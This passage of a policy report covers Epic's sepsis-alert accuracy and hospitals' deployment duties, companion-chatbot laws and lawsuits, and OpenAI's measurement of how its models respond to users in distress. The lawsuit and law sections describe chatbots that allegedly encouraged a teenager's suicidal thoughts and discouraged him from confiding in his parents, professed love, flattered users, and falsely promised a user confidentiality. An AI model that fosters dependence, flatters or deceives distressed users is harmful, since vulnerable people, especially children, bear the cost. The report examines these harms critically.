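The new version outperformed the old one at every site. But the threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across sites, so Michigan would have missed more cases, perhaps far more, if it had copied Emory's setting. Staff who responded to every alert, rather than only the first for each patient, would have to check 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within 12 hours.

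Epic's sepsis model can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a complete blood count. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the definition in that hour. The researchers left those cases out of the accuracy figures and did not measure whether the model reduced deaths. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

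Even a single hospital group can get several accuracy figures for the same model. Mass General Brigham ran the new model in nine hospitals in 2024, storing the scores without showing them to staff. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report an area under the curve of 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they applied to the same patients. Under the definition used to train the model, the figure fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors often order when they already suspect sepsis. A hospital that reads an accuracy figure in a brochure needs to know which definition the vendor used and whether it excluded scores from after doctors may already have suspected sepsis.

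### Why the same alert means less in another hospital

The share of alerts that are right depends on the patients as well as the model. Let p be the share of stays with sepsis, s the sensitivity (the share of sepsis cases the model flags) and c the specificity (the share of other patients it correctly leaves alone). Then

share of alerts that are right = sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)).

In the 2021 Michigan counts, the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%. Of every 1,000 stays, 70 involve sepsis, and the model flags 23 of them. It also flags 17% of the 930 stays without sepsis, or 158. So 23 of the 181 flagged stays, about one in eight, involve sepsis.

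The table below varies the sepsis rate and holds sensitivity and specificity fixed. The lower three rates come from Mass General Brigham. They include emergency visits that ended without admission, so they are lower than rates for admitted patients alone.

| Patients | Sepsis rate | Right alerts per 1,000 | False alerts per 1,000 | Alerts per real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2021 study | 7% | 23 | 158 | 8 |
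| Academic hospitals | 3.9% | 13 | 163 | 14 |
| Community hospitals | 2.3% | 8 | 166 | 23 |
| Critical access hospitals (small, mostly rural) | 0.9% | 3 | 168 | 58 |

The number of alerts hardly changes, so nurses at the smallest hospitals would do nearly the same work per 1,000 patients but find about an eighth as many cases.

In practice, sensitivity and specificity also vary between hospitals, sometimes in a hospital's favour. MetroHealth had the lowest sepsis rate of the four systems in the 2026 study, but a larger share of its alerts were correct than at Michigan, because the model's specificity was 96% at MetroHealth and 83% at Michigan. A developer can't work out the model's sensitivity or specificity at a new hospital from its own test data.

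The absence of an alert can also mislead. In the 2021 study, 5.4% of stays without an alert involved sepsis, compared with 6.6% of all stays, so a nurse had almost no reason to be reassured when no alert appeared.

### A deployer's list

These results suggest eight tasks for a hospital, similar to the duties of deployers under the EU AI Act. The closest American equivalent, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, is voluntary. The Joint Commission, the largest US accreditor of healthcare organisations, published it in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include hospitals and technology companies. The examples in the middle column of the table are invented.

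| Task | For a sepsis alert | In the 2025 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Check the intended population | Keep a model for adults off the children's ward | Ask vendors how, and for which populations, they tested the tool |
| Validate locally | Run it silently for six months and compare the scores with patients' records | Test or tune on local data |
| Set the alert threshold | Choose the lowest score that produces no more alerts than nurses can answer | No item |
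| Name who responds | The senior nurse on shift sees the patient within 15 minutes | Name who monitors the tool; nothing on who answers it |
| Train staff | Teach that most alerts are false and that silence doesn't rule out sepsis | Training for each role, including the tool's limits |
| Monitor drift | Recount right and missed cases every quarter and after each update | Regular checks, more frequent for tools that drive clinical decisions |
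| Report incidents | Log every case the model missed | Confidential, voluntary reports to an independent body |
| Be able to switch off | Name who can suspend alerts, on what evidence, and what replaces them | No item |

The guidance leaves out the two tasks that most need a number. An alert threshold is an acceptance criterion because it sets how many missed cases the hospital will tolerate in return for fewer false alarms. With the threshold set at 9, Epic's model at Mass General Brigham flagged 82% of sepsis cases and 19% of other patients, so staff would have checked about nine patients for each real case. The hospital can judge whether that is acceptable because it knows, as Epic doesn't, how many nurses are free to check them.

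In April 2020, the Michigan hospital had to deactivate the first model because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients so much that the model was producing a great many false alerts. Finlayson and colleagues described the case in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021.

The Joint Commission and CHAI prefer voluntary reporting because they fear that regulation would stifle innovation. If the AI is a regulated device, however, US hospitals must already report deaths it may have contributed to. The patient-safety organisation ECRI opened another channel in August (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). As with the emergency-call tool, all these channels depend on someone reviewing the scores after a death.

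CHAI followed the guidance with eight more detailed playbooks in May 2026, and the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification in June. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* explains that the certification covers how an organisation manages AI and does not validate individual products. Its standards do include evaluating and validating a tool's performance, so an assessor could reasonably ask for a hospital's local test results. But as with the European quality management standard, an organisation can pass with a badly chosen threshold.

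### What stays with the manufacturer

When software counts as a medical device, its manufacturer defines the intended use, writes the labelling and manages risk, usually under ISO 14971. The standard does not cover decisions about using a device in a particular clinical procedure, so the manufacturer's risk file does not determine whether a particular ward should act on an alert. The standard does require the manufacturer to keep collecting information after the sale, including from users, and to reassess the risks when that information changes them. For this, the manufacturer relies largely on hospitals to count missed cases.

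The missing first-hour scores show how the work is divided between manufacturer and hospital. A manufacturer could mention the problem in the manual, but it would be safer to have the display show "no score yet" until the blood count arrives. A hospital can't redesign the display, but it can speed up its blood tests or have nurses screen new arrivals by hand.

Another problem with retraining is that it leaves each hospital with a slightly different product from the one the manufacturer first tested. In 2022, Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to approve predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what risks they carry. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A plan for a sepsis model might allow retraining on local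 records, provided the new version catches at least as many cases as the old one on a held-out set of local patients. The hospital would still need to recheck its threshold, because a score of 30 may not mean the same thing after retraining.

### The 2026 changes to US guidance

American law exempts decision-support software from device regulation if it meets four conditions that Congress set in 2016. The software must not analyse medical images or certain signals, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out. It must also work with medical information, support a health professional's decisions, and let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations.

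The FDA revised its reading of these conditions on 6 January 2026. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A day later the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices, as Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports.

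Commissioner Marty Makary presented the revisions as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation". Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), points out that many existing policies remain and sees no fundamental deregulatory shift. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, think it was unusual to issue changes this big without public comment. They also note that the text never specifically mentions artificial intelligence.

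Probably not much has changed for sepsis alerts. *Clinical decision support* (2026), from the medical blog DocNotes, reports that software which detects sepsis or stroke from real-time data is still a device. The new policy matters more for slower tools, such as one that recommends an antibiotic once doctors have made a diagnosis. If such a tool falls outside FDA review, the hospital may be the first organisation other than the vendor to test it. Rules for generative AI are less settled. The American Hospital Association sent the FDA its recommendations on them in October, according to AHA News' *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026).

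The fourth condition assumes that a professional who can check a recommendation will do so. The exemption is only as safe as that assumption.

### When human oversight fails

With seven false alerts for every correct one, clinicians may start to ignore the system. They may also trust it too much. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The least experienced rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%. These were test readings with planted errors, so they show how much wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

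Training doesn't fully prevent over-reliance on AI. Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI. Those who received chatbot advice with deliberate errors in half the cases scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnosis than those who received correct advice. The trial was small and used written cases, but the result should worry a hospital that depends on a short course to prevent over-reliance.

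A third possibility is that clinicians lose skill and perform worse when the AI is off. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera and software can mark suspected growths on the screen. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced it for other procedures. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. That is 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000 examined (95% interval 16 to 105).

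The Polish study was not randomised and compared two periods of only three months each, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop. A Norwegian trial has since found no clear loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after AI use, and counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm.

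| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on but made no significant difference to the experienced group. Adjusted for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors' performance was no better or worse afterwards than before.

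The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. Their trial also can't exclude a sizeable loss. Its interval for the experienced doctors allows for a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

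A temporary loss would still matter when the software fails. A hospital can prepare by scheduling some sessions without AI and tracking detection rates in them to see whether staff could manage with the system switched off. For sepsis, the equivalent is to keep routine bedside checks for every patient, including those with low scores.

### Whether small hospitals can do this

Hackensack Meridian Health, a large New Jersey network, was the first organisation to earn the Joint Commission's certification. It had been refining its AI governance for years, according to *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification* (Hughes, 2026). For small clinics, by contrast, CHAI slides published by CHCANYS, an association of community health centres in New York State, list limited IT, small compliance teams, high staff turnover and little power to negotiate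 with vendors.

Olsen (2026) reports in *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* that the Joint Commission says its certification is meant to work for small rural clinics too. The playbooks come with templates, and the 2025 guidance lets hospitals scale monitoring to the risk and use vendors' tools for it. These measures help clinics that are short of staff, but they can't make up for having few patients.

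A rural hospital with 3,000 visits a year would see 27 sepsis cases annually at the 0.9% rate found in Mass General Brigham's critical access hospitals. If the model flagged 16 of them, its true sensitivity could be from about 40% to 75%. To measure a sensitivity of 60% to within ten points, the hospital would need about 92 cases, or more than three years of patients, and the vendor might well have updated the model by then. Mass General Brigham trained its version on about 250,000 encounters, and the rural hospital would need 83 years to collect that many. It could install a version trained elsewhere, but all four health systems in the 2026 validation had retrained theirs, so that study gives no accuracy figure for a hospital that can't retrain the model.

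The hospital can still do some of this work. Data from two months of visits would be enough to estimate the rate of false alerts to within about three percentage points. The hospital needs little data and no statistician to name who responds to alerts, teach staff what the absence of an alert means, and decide who can suspend the alerts.

Missed cases have to be measured on a larger scale. Ten such hospitals could gather 92 cases in about four months if they pooled their records, although the average might hide one hospital where the model does badly. The vendor is even better placed because it already has customers of every size, but it would be assessing its own product. A reasonable compromise would be for vendors to publish results by type of hospital, using a definition of sepsis they didn't choose, and for an outside body to check a sample.

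Until such results exist, a small hospital has good reason to hesitate before buying. Waiting also has a drawback, because a hospital with no specialist on duty at night may gain the most from an accurate warning.

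## Companion chatbots: laws that protect mental wellbeing

Several American states and China have drawn up rules for companion chatbots, although it is difficult to tell whether months of conversation with one have harmed someone's mental health. Mistakes by a hospital's sepsis model are much easier to count, because the hospital can usually find out afterwards whether a patient had sepsis. Most of the chatbot rules require procedures and notices, and few specify how much mental harm is too much.

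A companion chatbot is an AI system that people talk to for friendship, romance, advice or comfort. Replika, Character.AI and Nomi market theirs for this purpose. General assistants such as ChatGPT can also become companions, because they remember earlier chats and write warmly in the first person. Roughly half of teenagers have used a companion chatbot and 11% use one daily, according to figures in *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a bill on children's chatbots by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

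### A poor fit with product safety

Product-safety engineers look for a hazard that leads to an identifiable injury, such as a robot arm hitting someone's chest. A companion chatbot may contribute to harm through messages that a tester would not find defective if they reviewed each one separately. For example, telling a 14-year-old "I'm always here for you" is kind after one bad day at school, but it may be part of the harm if the chatbot says it every night for six months to a child who has stopped seeing friends.

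Testers can look for individual replies that are dangerous on their own, such as those that encourage a user's suicidal thoughts. An effect that builds up over thousands of messages is harder to test for, especially because the conversation adapts to each user.

Customer satisfaction is also a poor guide to a chatbot's effect on mental wellbeing. The Assembly committee cites a Stanford study in which flattering AI made people less willing to resolve their quarrels, yet they trusted it more and wanted to keep using it.

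### *Garcia* and the question of speech

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming a romantic attachment to a character on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants argued that the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, barred her claims.

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed but dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. Legal Newsline quotes her as saying she was "not prepared to hold that Character.AI's output is speech", and Cheddar reports that she added "at this stage". She accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words.

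Conway allowed product liability claims over defects in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not over the ideas its characters expressed. This distinction lets a court assess an app's design without assessing everything its characters say. But design and expression overlap, because having a character repeatedly profess love is both a design choice and a form of expression.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls the judge's First Amendment analysis cursory. No appeal court has ruled on the First Amendment question in this case, because Character.AI settled it and several similar lawsuits in early 2026 (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

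### *Raine* and the terms-of-use defence

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in them. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* makes seven claims: defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence, plus unfair competition, wrongful death and a claim on behalf of Adam's estate.

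OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT did not cause the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), it said Adam had reported suicidal thoughts that began years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Malik's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that the company also blamed misuse and relied on limits to its liability. Its terms barred anyone under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and told users not to bypass its safeguards.

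The misuse argument looks weak. In California, misuse fully excuses a manufacturer only if it was too unusual to foresee, although a jury can reduce damages for the user's share of the fault. A distressed teenager talking to a chatbot about suicide is easy to foresee, and ChatGPT's referrals show that OpenAI did foresee it. California also generally lets minors disown contracts, which makes it harder to hold a 16-year-old to a limit on liability.

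OpenAI has a better argument about causation. Many things contribute to a suicide, and nobody can know what would have happened in those months without the chatbot. A jury would have to decide whether ChatGPT was a substantial cause, though the family doesn't need to prove it was the only one.

The encyclopedia entry *Raine v. OpenAI* listed the case as ongoing in March 2026. In October, eight states also sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

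### Character.AI's ban on minors and its sale

In October 2025, under pressure from the lawsuits, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 the following month. It also introduced age checks. A year later it filed for bankruptcy, and its users' conversations were among the assets it could sell.

The attorneys general of 42 states and territories moved to block Character.AI's bankruptcy sale. According to Dupré, they counted more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. Many users had treated the characters as therapists or partners. In *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, Jones (2026) recounts that a character posing as a therapist produced the line "Anything you share here stays just between you and me" when consumer groups tested it.

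The company announced the auction results on 2 December 2026 in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a new company backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors, bid more than $32 million for the platform and planned to keep it running. Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The court scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December.

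When a platform is sold, the buyer receives adults' chat histories but not the accounts or data of under-18s. That protection depends on knowing who is under 18, so if a 15-year-old claimed to be 20 and the age checks missed it, the buyer gets that user's chats too.

### California's SB 243, clause by clause

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) on 13 October 2025, and most of it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over time. It exempts customer-service bots, simple voice assistants and bots limited to video-game topics.

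| Clause | Who benefits | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | Users, if a reasonable person would mistake it for a human | Whether the notice appears and is clear |
| Protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content, with referrals to crisis services | All users | Whether the operator has published it, and whether a test conversation triggers a referral |
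| Reminder at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | Users the operator knows are minors | The interval, with a stopwatch |
| Reasonable measures against sexual images and sexual encouragement | Users the operator knows are minors | Some failures, but not what counts as "reasonable" |
| Warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | All users | Whether it appears |
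| Annual report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, from 1 July 2027 | The public | The number of referrals and a description of the protocols |
| Right to sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Anyone a violation injures | The court record |

The second clause matters most, but it requires the operator to maintain a protocol without setting a success rate for it. An operator whose chatbot still produced a harmful reply could argue that it had a protocol and followed it. Referrals may also achieve little. In *Raine*, by OpenAI's count, ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times before the law required such referrals.

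The annual report will be hard to interpret. Suppose two platforms each have 2,000 users who express suicidal thoughts. The first detects 1,800 of them and refers each one once. The second detects and refers only 800, but also refers 1,000 people who were quoting song lyrics. Both would report 1,800 referrals. An earlier draft, described in the California Legislature's *SB 243*, would also have required operators to report how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide and to submit to independent audits, but lawmakers removed both requirements.

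The duties towards minors apply only if the operator "knows" a user's age, so a company could avoid them by not asking. Japan's guidelines have a similar weakness because they cover only harm within a business's control.

### Adam's Law

California addressed several of these problems in SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. It adds a chapter called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires operators either to determine users' ages, mainly from a signal that parents set on the device, or to give all users the protections meant for children.

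Operators that admit children must assess the risk of "covered harm" before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. Covered harm includes "severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child". This is the closest any of these laws comes to a threshold for mental harm. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies called the phrase nearly impossible to apply because children vary so much in maturity and resilience. Their objection has merit, because the children most at risk may already be depressed, and a chat that pushes one of them into a crisis might barely affect the "reasonable" child.

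Other parts of the law rely less on that definition. By default, operators must turn off all push notifications and, with some exceptions, the chatbot's memory of past conversations. They must also limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. An inspector can check all this with a test account.

The time limits resemble the force limits for robots, but ISO based the force limits on measurements of pain, while the Assembly committee's analysis cites no study to support a limit of one hour or two. The daily limit also applies to each operator separately, so a child could spend two hours with one company's chatbot and two more with another's.

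Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest, discouraging breaks, flattering excessively or encouraging reliance on them for emotional support. A child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue, but emotional harm counts only if it amounts to "serious emotional distress". Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one.

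Independent audits return, with the first due by 2029, but companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. Character.AI's whole platform sold for about $32 million, so a company like it would almost certainly be exempt, even if it readmitted children.

Adam's Law also seems to leave a six-month gap in some protections for children. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's whole clause on minors, after the trade group TechNet complained that the two sets of duties overlapped. The deletion has no delayed start, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, but the replacement duties don't begin until 1 July. As the text reads, California won't require break reminders for children during those six months, though its suicide protocol will still apply.

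### New York, Illinois and China

New York's first companion chatbot law took effect on 5 November 2025, before California's. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect and address users' suicidal thoughts. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) also requires operators to tell all users, including adults, that they are not talking to a human. This notice must appear at the start of a chat and every three hours after that, but the opening notice need not appear more than once a day. Only the attorney general enforces these duties.

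New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a stricter law for minors on 28 October 2026. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, it bans twelve kinds of "unsafe AI companion features", including outputs that suggest the chatbot is human, imply a relationship with the user or flatter them. The ban also applies to any user whose age the company hasn't checked. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) notes that the ban can apply to a chatbot even if it isn't marketed as a companion.

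Illinois enacted a law in August 2025 that allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. These professionals may use AI for administrative work, but may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations or make treatment decisions on its own. The state has to prove only that someone offered therapy without a licensed professional providing it, not that a chatbot harmed anyone. A company can avoid much of the law by describing its chatbot as a friend rather than as therapy.

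China's internet regulator published draft measures on human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft would address users' psychology more extensively than the American laws do, by requiring providers to assess users' emotions and dependence and to intervene in extreme cases.

| Rule | Start | Main duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, AI therapy | August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy | State regulator, up to $10,000 per violation |
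| New York, companions | 5 November 2025 | Suicide protocol; notice at the start and every three hours | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Protocol, notices, reports | Lawsuits by injured people |
| China, draft of December 2025 | Draft for comment | Reminder after two hours; a human takes over when a user clearly expresses suicidal intent; guardian's consent for minors' emotional companions | Government regulators |
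| New York, minors | 1 January 2027 | Ban on twelve kinds of feature | Attorney general, up to $25,000 per violation |
| California, Adam's Law | 1 July 2027 for most duties | Risk assessment, default limits, prohibited outputs, audits | Prosecutors; children and their parents |

### Why lawmakers chose procedures

A limit on mental harm would need an agreed link between conversation and injury. Researchers could not ethically test a child's attachment to a chatbot the way they tested pain for the robot limits. People who are already lonely or unwell may also use companion chatbots more, so simple comparisons between users and non-users can mislead. A regulator can check whether a company has a crisis protocol without establishing that link.

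Free speech protections also push American lawmakers towards procedural rules such as time limits, which, unlike a ban on flattery, apply whatever the chatbot writes. The Assembly committee defended the June draft of Adam's Law by arguing that it mostly covered abhorrent content that a human adult would be liable for saying to a child. That is true of sexual messages, but it is legal for an adult to praise a child excessively. If companies challenge the California and New York laws, the rules on flattery will probably be among the hardest to defend.

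Even requiring a notice can raise constitutional objections. In November 2026, New York Governor Hochul vetoed a bill that would have required generative AI systems to warn users about inaccurate information. She objected that it would also cover artistic content that isn't meant to be factual (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*).

Privacy limits what companies can reasonably do. To detect distress, an operator must scan intimate conversations. Adam's Law also requires it to keep some records of serious self-harm risk for at least three years. The Character.AI auction shows what can happen to such records when a company runs out of money. Alerts to parents can endanger a child whose problem is at home, so California makes an exception when an alert would risk serious harm.

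Age checks involve a similar trade-off. A birth date reveals little about a user but is easy to fake, while an identity document is more reliable but reveals to the company who is confiding in its chatbot. According to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, New York requires companies to offer a method that doesn't rely on government identification and to delete the age data afterwards. California's device signal reveals only an age bracket, but a child using a parent's phone will register as an adult.

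### Too weak, or too strict

James Steyer, head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, called SB 243 "basically a Nothing Burger", as quoted in The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*. His group had withdrawn its support after lawmakers weakened the bill.

The criticism is most convincing when applied to notices. Research quoted by the Assembly committee suggests that users often know their companion isn't a person and feel attached to it anyway, so most of them learn nothing from a reminder every three hours. Young children may benefit more, but people can learn to dismiss a message without changing what they do, as with Tesla's attention warnings.

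Defenders of SB 243 can reply that it sets a minimum and doesn't replace other law. Families can still sue over a defective design, and SB 243 gives them an additional claim. Tom Pickett, who runs the mental health company Headspace, called the law a "reasonable balance" in Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025).

The opposite objection is that strict rules take chatbots away from people they help. The Assembly committee quotes researchers who found that companions can offer comfort when people are ill, grieving or short of human support, often alongside friends and family. In 2025, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter California bill, because he feared it could amount to a total ban for minors. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, the Business Council of New York State made the same complaint about New York's law for minors.

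Supporters of New York's approach can answer that the state bans features, so a child can still get algebra help from a chatbot that doesn't pretend to be a friend. But no developer can guarantee that a language model will never flatter anyone. Suppose a chatbot sends minors a million replies a day and one in 100,000 breaks a rule. If a court counted each of those ten replies as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $250,000 a day, and many companies would rather exclude children. California's standard of "reasonable measures" allows for some failures, though it is unclear how many.

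The default settings in Adam's Law seem the most promising compromise. They change the product, which Guide 51 ranks above adding warnings, and they don't require a regulator to judge individual sentences. A tutoring chatbot is less useful without a record of last week's lesson, but a parent can switch the memory back on. Teenagers whose parents won't link an account don't have that option, and they may have the fewest other people to talk to.

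### Early signs of compliance

TechNet told the Assembly committee in July 2026 that there was "no empirical record" on which to judge SB 243. Companies have changed their products. OpenAI announced parental controls and alerts for acute distress in September 2025, Meta announced controls for its AI characters in October, and Character.AI announced its ban on minors' chats later that month. All three announcements came before SB 243 took effect, and the committee presents them as responses to lawsuits and public concern. The changes are therefore weak evidence that the statute works, although the companies may have made them partly because they expected it.

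Outsiders could already check whether companies meet some of their duties by reading the published protocols or timing the notices New York requires every three hours. California's first official figures are not due until after 1 July 2027. They will cover crisis service referrals made in 2026, but not how many people contacted a service after seeing a referral.

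## Measuring mental harm in general-purpose chatbots

The laws on companion chatbots mostly require companies to have a crisis protocol but do not specify how often the chatbot must respond well. Some developers of general-purpose chatbots have started measuring how often theirs do. They rarely know what happens to a user after a conversation, so they mostly grade the chatbot's replies.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives unusually detailed figures. It describes an update to GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model at the time, that changed how the model responded to people in distress.

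### OpenAI's three categories

OpenAI began by choosing three categories to look for. The first is psychosis or mania, which includes delusions and states of abnormally high energy. The second is suicide and self-harm. The third is emotional reliance, which covers signs that someone is attached to the chatbot at the expense of real relationships, obligations or their own wellbeing. Depression has no separate category because OpenAI considered that its work on suicide already addressed the most acute cases.

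For each category, OpenAI wrote a guide to good and bad replies, which it calls a taxonomy. If a user prefers the chatbot to real people, a good reply encourages contact with others. If a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, a good reply is kind but doesn't confirm the belief. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal replies, rating the model's replies or advising on the approach. A grader can use a taxonomy to check a single reply, which is much easier than checking whether a company has protected someone's mental wellbeing.

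OpenAI then ran an automated grader on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each category. Separately, psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 replies from the new model and older models.

| Category | Weekly users showing possible signs | Compliant replies, August to October 2025 version | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% to 92% | 39% |
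| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 77% to 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 50% to 97% | 42% |

The clinicians saw a smaller improvement than the automated scores suggest, and a 39% reduction still leaves 61% of the undesired replies. The two columns use different older models as baselines, so their figures aren't directly comparable. The clinicians' ratings are probably the better evidence, because OpenAI used the taxonomies both to train the model and to grade it. A model trained this way should do well on the automated tests.

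OpenAI estimates that replies falling short of its taxonomies in live traffic dropped by 65% in the first two categories and by about 80% for emotional reliance. OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, so the failure rate in the tests is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use.

### When clinicians disagree

The clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of the replies they rated. Suppose each clinician has the same chance, a, of giving the verdict that most clinicians would give, and that they make their errors independently. Two of them agree if both give that verdict or neither does:

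share of replies on which two clinicians agree = a² + (1 − a)².

If agreement is 71% to 77%, a is between 0.82 and 0.87, so a typical clinician would disagree with the majority on 13% to 18% of replies.

A compliance score of 97% means that nearly all replies follow OpenAI's taxonomy as applied by an automated grader, so it can't show that almost every clinician would approve of almost every reply. A developer can use the score to detect a large change, such as the rise from 27% to 92%, but a difference of two or three points between models probably means little for patients.

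### From a report to a release test

OpenAI already tested new models on suicide and self-harm. In October 2025, it added other mental health emergencies and emotional reliance to the standard tests for future releases.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes tests built from real conversations. OpenAI made them harder than its older tests because recent models had come close to the maximum score on those. It runs the new tests without ChatGPT's other safeguards to see whether the model itself is safe enough. In some of the self-harm tests, no single message reveals the danger and the model has to infer it from the whole conversation. Separate tests for users under 18 cover topics including eating disorders and emotional reliance.

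Astra performed as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all the safety evaluations. This comparison doesn't establish what failure rate is acceptable. If a standard only required each model to match the last one, a new model could pass with whatever failure rate the last one had.

### Rare conditions in a very large population

The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users. At that size, the 0.15% who show possible signs of suicidal planning or intent amount to 1.2 million people, and the 0.07% who show possible signs of psychosis or mania amount to 560,000. Some people belong to more than one category, so the figures can't be added together. They also don't show that ChatGPT caused the distress. If ChatGPT gave a dangerous reply to one in 1,000 of those 1.2 million people, that would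 be 1,200 people a week.

By February 2026 the audience had passed 900 million, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The same 0.15% of that audience would be 1.35 million people.

Finding these people is difficult because they are a small share of users, just as a sepsis alert is less useful in a hospital with few sepsis cases. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector catches 90% of the people with signs of suicidal intent and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would catch 1.08 million of the 1.2 million people, but it would also flag about 8 million of the other 798.8 million, so 88% of its flags would be false. At five minutes per flag, the company would need about 19,000 full-time reviewers to check them all.

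A second, equally accurate check of only the flagged users would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first check's.

| | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct | People missed |
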